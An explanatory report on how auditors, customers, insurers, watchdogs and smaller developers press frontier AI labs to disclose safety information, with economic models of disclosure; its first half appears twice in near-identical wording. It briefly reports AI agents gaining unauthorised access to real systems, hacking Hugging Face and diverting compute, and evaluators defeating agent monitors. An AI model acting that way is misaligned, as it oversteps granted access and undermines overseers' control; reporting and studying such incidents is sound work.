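# How auditors, customers and smaller AI firms press frontier AI labs to be open about safety

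## The outsiders, the labs and what openness means

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 they are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). They know more than anyone else about what their models can do, how the models fail and how well the safeguards work, and they decide much of what everyone else learns about these things.

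Many other organisations would like to know more. Some test AI systems for a living. Others run their business on a lab's model, insure companies that do, build smaller models of their own or campaign for safer AI. None of them can order a lab to do anything, but they can argue, publish and take their money elsewhere. They use these means to get labs to publish safety information, give outsiders access to check it, and cooperate on safety problems the companies share. Openness about safety covers all three.

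### Where the frontier begins

Definitions of "frontier" differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and counts its developer as large if annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

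Some companies are both labs and outsiders. When the White House presented a voluntary safety accord on 29 September 2026, leaders of the five labs signed it, as did the head of Nvidia, which mostly sells the chips the others train on. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies build models and have published safety policies for them, and both also sell access to other labs' models.

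### The outsiders

Evaluators test a lab's models or review its safety claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's admission that such benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

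Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell tools that monitor AI coding agents. It still tests frontier models, so some of the labs it evaluates are also possible customers. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds open tools for looking inside AI systems. In its donor appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, Transluce reports that AI developers have used these tools to align frontier models and governments have used them to assess risks to the public.

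An audit is narrower than an evaluation because it checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, but deeper because it uses information the public cannot see. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that Google has run with AVERI, in which the company cannot see the evaluator's test prompts.

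Downstream firms build on, resell or run their business with a lab's model. The consulting firm Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to large businesses, and since September 2026 it has also had a contract to supply evaluators who work inside Anthropic. NPR pointed out that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Most downstream firms are only customers, and they may be harmed when a model misbehaves.

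Smaller developers such as Cohere train their own models below the frontier. Cohere has published a safety policy, as have Magic, Naver and G42, although the pressure to do so falls mainly on the largest companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 20 companies that had pledged to publish such a policy, 12 of which had done so by December 2025. Mistral AI, the French developer, was among those that had not.

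Insurers are involved because somebody has to pay when AI causes a loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists two people from the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI systems, among its co-authors. Watchdogs are campaigning or research groups that publicly compare the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, regularly publishes an index of the labs' safety practices.

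### What they ask for

The document outsiders see most often is the system card, which a lab publishes with a new model. It summarises the tests the lab ran, the results and the safeguards it added. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) defines it similarly. Anthropic released one with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Cards vary considerably in how much a reader can follow, and NPR noted that they can give few details of how a lab reached its results.

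A lab's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for, what level of each is alarming and what the lab will do if a model reaches it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the oldest. One threshold in its 2025 version is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that reaches it must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, commits the company not to release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Labs can rewrite these policies when they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, numbered 3.0 to 3.4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks,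 also describes commitments so vague that a reader can't predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

In a risk report, the lab goes further and makes a case about how much danger its models currently pose and why it thinks that danger is acceptable. Anthropic published one in August 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, METR then reviewed the parts on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and on AI that automates AI research.

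On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and said it planned an independent review with METR. The same month, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Outside evaluators may get a few days with a finished model or weeks with a lab's internal systems. In March 2026 a METR employee published the results of three weeks spent trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and reported several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported on the same exercise at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators get more access still, because their staff work inside the lab for a period, with access to internal systems and employees. The main reason for wanting this, given in Apollo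 Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The trouble arose much earlier in development. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, on terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged weaker than its chief executive had promised.

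Outside evaluators learn confidential information when a lab gives them access, so the lab usually wants to see their report before it is published. The lab may have confidential material redacted, but evaluators insist on keeping editorial control, the power to decide what the report concludes. Readers cannot easily tell whether a lab has redacted a report or controlled its conclusions. METR tried to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a shared assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

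Joint work on safety is the least visible item on the list. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, also share safety information under a voluntary agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of how that sharing works are public.

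### How much an outsider can check

Nearly all of these documents come from the company they describe. The problem, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that labs define what safety means, test whether they meet their own definition and interpret the results. One practical reason is that the labs employ many of the people who know how to run the tests. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, starts from that concentration of expertise and concludes that government should let the companies design their safety practices and then verify the companies' claims.

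*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers against a six-part rubric for whether somebody else could reproduce them from the published material alone. Only 21%, about 13 claims, passed. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or the reader lacked access to something the test depended on. For example, if a lab reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, nobody outside can repeat the measurement without the requests and a rule for what counts as a refusal.

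The figure should be read with care because Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, uses his own rubric, and covers claims about performance and reliability as well as safety. A claim that fails the audit may still be true. But a larger study points to a similar conclusion. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. It found 38.1% of all the claims well supported, but only 26.3% of those about safety. The documents come from many kinds of developers, so the study provides little evidence about the frontier labs in particular, but it suggests that safety claims are harder to back up than others.

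## The outsiders, the labs and what openness means

A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 they are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). They know more than anyone else about what their models can do, how the models fail and how well the safeguards work, and they decide much of what the rest of the world learns about these things.

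Many other organisations would like to know more. Some test AI systems for a living. Others run their business on a lab's model, insure companies that do, build smaller models of their own or campaign for safer AI. None of them can order a lab to do anything, but they can argue, publish and take their money elsewhere. They use these means to press labs to be open about safety, which covers publishing safety information, giving outsiders access to check it, and cooperating on safety problems that the companies share.

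### Where the frontier begins

Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and counts its developer as large if annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

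Some companies are both labs and outsiders. When the White House presented a voluntary safety accord on 29 September 2026, leaders of the five labs signed it, as did the head of Nvidia, which mostly sells the chips the labs train on. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies build models and have published safety policies for them, and both also sell customers access to other labs' models.

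### The outsiders

Evaluators test a lab's models or review its safety claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's admission that such benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

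In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models scheme against their developers, announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared social purpose. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell tools that monitor AI coding agents. It still tests frontier models, so some of the labs it evaluates are also possible customers. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds open tools for looking inside AI systems. In *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors, Transluce reports that AI developers have used these tools to align frontier models and that governments have used them to assess risks to the public.

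An audit is more formal. The auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the public cannot see. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot Google has run with AVERI in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts.

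Downstream firms build on, resell or run their business with a lab's model. The consulting firm Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to large businesses. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would also supply evaluators to work inside the lab, and NPR pointed out that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. Most downstream firms are only customers, and they may be harmed when a model misbehaves.

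Smaller developers such as Cohere train their own models below the frontier. Cohere has published a safety policy, as have Magic, Naver and G42. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 20 companies had pledged to publish such a policy and 12 had done so by December 2025. Mistral AI, the French developer, was among those that had not.

Insurers are involved because somebody has to pay when AI causes a loss. Two people from the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI systems, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Watchdogs are campaigning or research groups that compare the labs in public. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly publishes an index of the labs' safety practices.

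### What they ask for

The document outsiders see most often is the system card, which a lab publishes with a new model. It summarises the tests the lab ran, the results and the safeguards it added; Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) defines it similarly. Anthropic released one with its Claude Opus 5.5 model in September 2026. Cards differ a good deal in how much a reader can follow, and NPR noted that they can give few details of how a lab arrived at its results.

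A safety framework is a lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what level they become alarming and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the 2025 version, for example, a model must have stronger safeguards if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company not to release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

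Labs can rewrite these policies when they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. The policies can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, describes commitments that don't let a reader predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

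A risk report is a lab's argument about how much danger its models currently pose and why that danger is acceptable. Anthropic published one in August 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, METR then reviewed two parts of it, one on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and one on AI that automates AI research.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR. In the same month, agents running on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

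An outside evaluator may get a few days with a finished model, or weeks with a lab's internal systems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators get more access, because their staff work inside the lab for a period, with access to internal systems and employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for wanting this, which is that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the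 terms weaker than the company's chief executive had promised.

Outside evaluators learn a lab's secrets, so the lab will usually want to see their report before it comes out. Redacting confidential material is different from editorial control, the power to decide what the report concludes, which evaluators want to keep for themselves. Readers cannot easily tell which of the two a lab has done. METR addressed this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

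Joint safety work is the hardest of these for outsiders to see. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published findings. Members of the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also share information under a voluntary agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of how that sharing works are public.

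### How much an outsider can check

Nearly all of these documents come from the company they describe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that labs define what safety means, test whether they meet their own definition and interpret the results. One practical reason is that the labs employ many of the people who know how to run the tests. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, accepts that expertise is concentrated in the labs and defends a system in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims.

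In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers against a six-part rubric for whether someone else could reproduce them from the published material alone. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or the reader lacked access to something the test depended on. For example, if a lab reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, nobody outside can repeat the measurement without the requests and a rule for what counts as a refusal.

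The figure needs some care because Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept and designed its rubric. The claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety, and a claim that fails the audit may still be true. A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, points the same way. It rated 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. It found good support for 38.1% of all the claims and 26.3% of the safety claims. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so this is weak evidence about the frontier labs, but it suggests that safety claims are harder to back up than others.

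Labs could fix much of this, but not all of it, by writing more carefully. Brundage and colleagues point out that some details ought to stay confidential, and that a layperson could not interpret many of the rest. They propose the method investors rely on for company accounts, where an independent expert reads the private material and publishes a conclusion. Even this has limits with AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

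### What the law compels

At the end of 2026, the law requires only part of this openness. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) criticise the law for not specifying what information these summaries should include. New York's RAISE Act brings similar duties on 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. No American or EU law in force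 yet requires a lab to let in outside evaluators, though the EU's AI Act recommends them. Everything beyond these legal duties is voluntary, including embedded evaluators, joint testing and the commitments in the White House accord.

### Three kinds of pressure

Outsiders who want more than the law gives them can press in three ways, which differ in what the lab stands to lose.

Normative pressure is a statement of what a responsible lab does. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories held that every frontier company should embed independent evaluators, that the evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that no payment should depend on what they find. The letter contained no threat, and a lab that ignored it would lose at most the good opinion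 of its own staff and of people it respects. The signatories had one advantage, because the heads of several labs had just called for embedded evaluators themselves.

Reputational pressure threatens a lab's standing with a wider audience, such as the public, lawmakers or the researchers it hopes to hire. It depends on a comparison or an exposure that people will notice, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* supplies both. Its reviewers credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to outside audits, but in the same table urged it to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its policy. They also criticized the big labs' frameworks in general, partly for sometimes lacking independent audits. Charnock and colleagues expect comparison to matter most when a rival has visibly done better, because labs like to look "best in class".

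Commercial pressure threatens a lab's sales, insurance or capital. Business customers can require safety reporting in their contracts. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie, Tam advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for such obligations. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI. They also want a quick decision on insurers' requests for exclusions, the clauses that take a type of loss out of a policy. An insurer has much more reason to ask a lab for proof of safety if it has to cover AI losses than if it may exclude them.

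*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why money affects how open labs are about safety. Speed brings a lab funding, staff and market share. If one lab alone invites hostile outsiders to try to refute its safety results, it spends time and effort while its competitors carry on, so each lab has reason to wait for the others. A large buyer can change this by asking every supplier to undergo the same checks. A lab that has already done so then has a selling point, and the contract makes up for what it spent by going first.

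## Why a lab might give in: silence, reputation and the threat to leave

Normative, reputational and commercial pressure can move a lab only if it loses something by staying quiet. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a seller always loses by staying quiet about its product's quality. Those conditions rarely hold for AI safety, and outsiders can learn where to apply pressure by looking at how they fail.

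### How silence unravels

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) considers a seller who knows how good the product is and buyers who don't. The seller may not lie, because buyers can check any claim afterwards for free, but may reveal as little as it likes. In one example, a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer can work out that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can infer that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number. Economists call this process unravelling.

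Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman conceals is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. By the same reasoning, if a lab publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, buyers should assume the result was bad, so the lab should publish without anyone ordering it to.

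Suppose, for example, that five labs have safety quality scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 points. Customers cannot see these scores. They value each lab at the score they believe it has, and they assume every silent lab has the average score of all the silent labs.

All five labs start out silent, and customers credit each with the average score, 50. If disclosure is free, the labs at 90 and 70 gain by publishing their scores, so they do. The three labs left have an average of 30, so the lab at 50 now gains 20 points by publishing. That leaves the labs at 30 and 10 with an average of 20, so the lab at 30 publishes too. The lab at 10 is now the only silent one, so customers can infer its score and it gains nothing by publishing.

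Suppose disclosure takes staff time and legal review and gives information to rivals, which together amount to a loss of 15 or 25 points for a lab. The lab publishes only if it gains more than that.

| Cost of disclosure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Labs still silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silent labs get 50; labs at 90 and 70 publish | Silent labs get 30; lab at 50 publishes | Silent labs get 20; lab at 30 publishes | 10 |
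| 15 | Silent labs get 50; labs at 90 and 70 publish | Silent labs get 30; lab at 50 publishes | Silent labs get 20; nobody publishes | 30 and 10 |
| 25 | Silent labs get 50; lab at 90 publishes | Silent labs get 40; lab at 70 publishes | Silent labs get 30; nobody publishes | 50, 30 and 10 |

If disclosure costs 25, the middling lab stays silent, and its silence protects the worst lab. Customers credit both with 30 points, which underrates the middling lab, at 50, by 20 points and overrates the worst lab, at 10, by the same amount.

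### Why silence survives

In practice, sellers often keep quiet. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, treats why unravelling fails as one of three key theoretical issues in the field. Economists have several explanations, and most apply to AI labs.

The simplest reason for silence is the cost of disclosure. In a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, managers face a fixed cost of disclosure and publish only news above a certain threshold. Richarson (2001) summarises this line of work in *Discretionary Disclosure*. A higher cost raises the threshold, as in the table, while more precise information lowers it, because withholding a precise figure harms a firm more than withholding a vague one. By this logic, an evaluator who replaces a lab's general impression with an exact measurement makes silence more damaging to the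 lab, so long as outsiders know that the measurement exists.

Buyers in Grossman's example can see that the seller has counted the apples, but outsiders often don't know whether someone has information to disclose. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asks why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. He argues that investors cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none.

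Suppose disclosure is again free for the five labs, but customers think there is an even chance that a silent lab simply has no results, in which case they take it to be an average lab, worth 50. The labs at 90 and 70 publish as before. Customers then value a silent lab at 40, halfway between 50 and the remaining labs' average of 30, so the lab at 50 publishes too. That lowers the value of a silent lab to 35, halfway between 50 and the new average of 20, so the labs at 30 and 10 stay silent even though publishing is free.

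Outsiders often cannot tell which tests an AI lab has run, especially on models it uses only internally. Even a vague safety framework helps, because a lab that has promised to test for a particular danger cannot easily claim later that it has no results.

Unravelling also fails if people read too little into silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or leave the report blank. A receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If receivers had been as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer, they would have guessed 1 whenever the report was blank, and every sender with a higher number would have reported it.

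Senders reported high numbers but withheld low ones. On average, they predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about a blank report, at least without repeated feedback. A game about numbers differs considerably from choosing an AI supplier, and a purchasing department may be warier than a laboratory volunteer. But AI customers lack that feedback, and may buy from a lab for years without learning what it left out of its system cards, unless an incident reveals it.

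In the five-lab example, fully trusting customers would keep rating every silent lab at 50, no matter which labs had already published, so only the labs at 90 and 70 would gain by publishing.

A lab can also publish a great deal and reveal little. In a separate experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this mostly worked to their advantage because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The receivers understood why a sender might want to be complicated, but they were overconfident about their ability to interpret complicated reports. Labs could use the same tactic under laws such as California's, which leave them a good deal of freedom over how they report.

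In one version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported, but still doesn't know how much worse it is. Many system cards are long enough for this to matter, and a reader with only an hour depends on whoever chose what goes in the summary.

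Finally, the original argument applies only to claims that buyers can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no clear meaning. Chaudhury's audit suggested that many safety claims are also too vague to verify.

Grossman's partial remedy for such cases is to guarantee the outcome. A buyer cannot easily check how well a car is built but can see it break down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers then treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. An AI lab could likewise offer to pay for the damage its agents do. However, Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on how well the product is made. The damage an AI agent does also depends on what the customer gives it access to, so a careful lab could reasonably refuse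 a full warranty, and customers would learn less from a refusal.

### The lab's calculation

These complications fit into one inequality. A lab discloses when the expected loss from silence is greater than the cost of disclosure:

V × (q − s) + p × D > C

Here q is the safety quality that customers and other audiences would credit the lab with if it disclosed, and s is the quality they would credit it with if it stayed silent. V is what each point of that credit is worth to the lab in sales, recruits or political goodwill. The withheld information comes out anyway with probability p, and D is the extra damage the lab suffers if people learn it hid something. C is the full cost of disclosure. In the table, V was 1 and p was 0, so only q, s and C mattered.

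Each kind of outsider can move some of these terms more easily than others.

| Outsider | Term it can move | How |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs | s | They point out which labs are silent, so that readers stop giving them the benefit of the doubt |
| Evaluators | q and p | They make a good result believable, and may find a bad one that the lab withheld |
| Customers, insurers and investors | V | They attach money to safety |
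| Smaller developers | s and p | They show that disclosure is feasible, and report harm that a lab's models do to them |
| Governments | C and D | They can protect confidential filings and punish concealment |

Some of these terms don't help with the worst labs. In the table's last row, disclosure costs 25 points and three labs are silent. If customers come to care twice as much about safety, V rises from 1 to 2, and the lab at 50 now gains 40 points by publishing. The lab at 30 would gain only 20, less than the cost, so it stays silent. The lab at 10 gains nothing whatever V is, because once it is the only silent lab, customers already rate it at 10.

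If the risk of exposure adds a p × D of 6, the lab at 50 publishes, since 20 plus 6 is more than 25. The lab at 30 publishes only if p × D is more than 15, and the lab at 10 only if it is more than 25. Customers could also get every lab to publish by refusing to buy from any silent lab, however good they think it is. That pushes s below even the worst lab's true quality, which ordinary scepticism never does.

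Exposure can be very expensive and still come too late to change a company's mind. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which could shut off the engine while a car was moving and disable its airbags. The company knew that the switch performed inadequately but took about ten years to recall the 2.5 million vehicles. It eventually paid $625 million on 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government. D was very large, but for most of that decade anyone at the company deciding whether to speak could tell themselves that p was small.

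V has its own weakness when the danger is a catastrophe. In a comment on the same essay, one reader argued that a customer has little reason to prefer a supplier that makes human extinction slightly less likely, because all of humanity bears that risk and the customer bears only a tiny share. Companies care too little about their own greenhouse gas emissions for the same reason. The essay's writer replied that preventing catastrophe overlaps with protecting the customer. An AI agent that diverts computing power to run unauthorised tasks may be an early sign of something much worse, and the customer who pays for the computing wants to prevent it anyway.

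Both points seem right, and together they suggest that commercial pressure will lead labs to disclose more about failures that cost customers money than about rare disasters. To get labs to be open about rare disasters, outsiders have to rely more on reputation, exposure and law.

### Leaving and complaining

Unravelling explains why a lab might publish a test result, but it explains less about requests that need negotiation, such as letting evaluators work inside the company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways dissatisfied customers can put pressure on a firm. They can stop buying, which he called exit, or complain and push for change, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but the firm sees only a fall in sales and has to guess the reason. Voice gives the firm the reason, but it takes effort and is easier to ignore unless the customer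 can credibly threaten to leave.

Losing a customer hurts a firm only if it expects to profit from that customer. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which prices stay above the cost of production, and sellers keep quality high to avoid losing those future profits. By the same logic, a lab has little reason to fear losing a customer on whom it earns almost nothing. A customer with high switching costs isn't much of a threat either, because it is less likely to leave.

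Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained loudest. His example was the Nigerian railway, which lost its most demanding customers to road haulage and, with public money to fall back on, had little reason to improve. If the most safety-conscious buyers leave an AI lab over its secrecy, the remaining customers are less likely to press it to be open.

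Having few sellers makes this worse. Hirschman pointed out that when all the firms in a market share a fault, unhappy customers may just switch between them. One lab's disappointed customers move to a second lab while the second lab's move to the first, and neither loses revenue. Leaving puts pressure on the labs only once one of them is visibly better than the rest at what customers want. Until then, a few large customers complaining together probably have more influence than many small ones leaving separately.

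Economists disagree about how having few sellers affects voluntary disclosure. In Grossman's model the number of sellers makes no difference, and even a monopolist discloses everything if its buyers are rational. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) models firms whose products differ in several ways and whose customers want different things. It finds that a firm may stay silent even when disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad. Better-informed customers compare products more closely, so the firms compete harder on price and can all end up with lower profits. This could apply to AI labs, which compete on capability, price and reliability as well as safety. Each lab may prefer that customers can't easily compare their safety. That would change if even one lab had a clear lead in safety and customers were willing to pay for it.

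### From campaign to habit

Labs sometimes adopt a practice mainly because respectable companies already do. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how this happens among governments in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Promoters of a new standard first try to persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the rest follow quickly, more to keep their standing with their peers than because of any new argument. Eventually the practice becomes a habit that hardly anyone debates, often supported by laws and professional training.

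Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a new norm at roughly a third of states, and noted that some states matter more than others. A ban on landmines, for example, needs the support of countries that make or use them. In a market of five labs, a third is about two companies, so promoters of a standard have few people to persuade and it could spread within months. With so few labs, a single refusal also does far more damage, since the lab that refuses may have the most dangerous models.

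Safety frameworks have followed roughly this course. All five frontier labs had one by the end of 2025, and California law now requires them. But their contents are far from settled, as Anthropic's frequent rewriting of its own framework shows.

The economic and political accounts differ over which lab should disclose first. If unravelling drives disclosure, the lab with the best results goes first and the lab with the worst holds out longest. If a norm is spreading, the first lab may be no safer than its rivals but have staff or leaders who care more about what the norm's promoters think. A lab that publishes embarrassing findings early fits the political account better, unless it expected the findings to come out anyway.

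### When silence is reasonable

A lab can have good reasons to keep quiet about its safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay whose writer describes parts of it as speculative, lists many of them, along with some bad ones. One good reason is that if a lab pays for research that makes its model safer and then publishes it, rivals can free-ride on the work. Safer models are often more useful too, and some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing can give competitors an advantage unrelated to safety.

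The same thing seems to happen with self-driving cars. The essay cites an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive asset, and one called data "the new gold". But another pointed out that many companies were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly collecting the same data.

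Free-riding is a much better reason for withholding methods than for withholding results. A lab can publish how often its model helped with a dangerous request without explaining how it trained the model to refuse, and that number is far more useful to buyers than to rivals. But safety information can sometimes reveal methods too. People in the self-driving study worried that the way a company collects, stores and labels its crash data would reveal how its software works. A detailed account of an AI safety test could also reveal something about how the lab trains its models.

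Security is a stronger reason for silence. Publishing a working method for defeating a model's safeguards helps people who want to misuse the model, at least until the lab fixes the problem. Early findings may also cause false alarm, and openness can draw attacks on the lab. According to the essay, though, most of the safety work that labs leave unpublished probably stays that way for duller reasons, such as the time it takes to write up.

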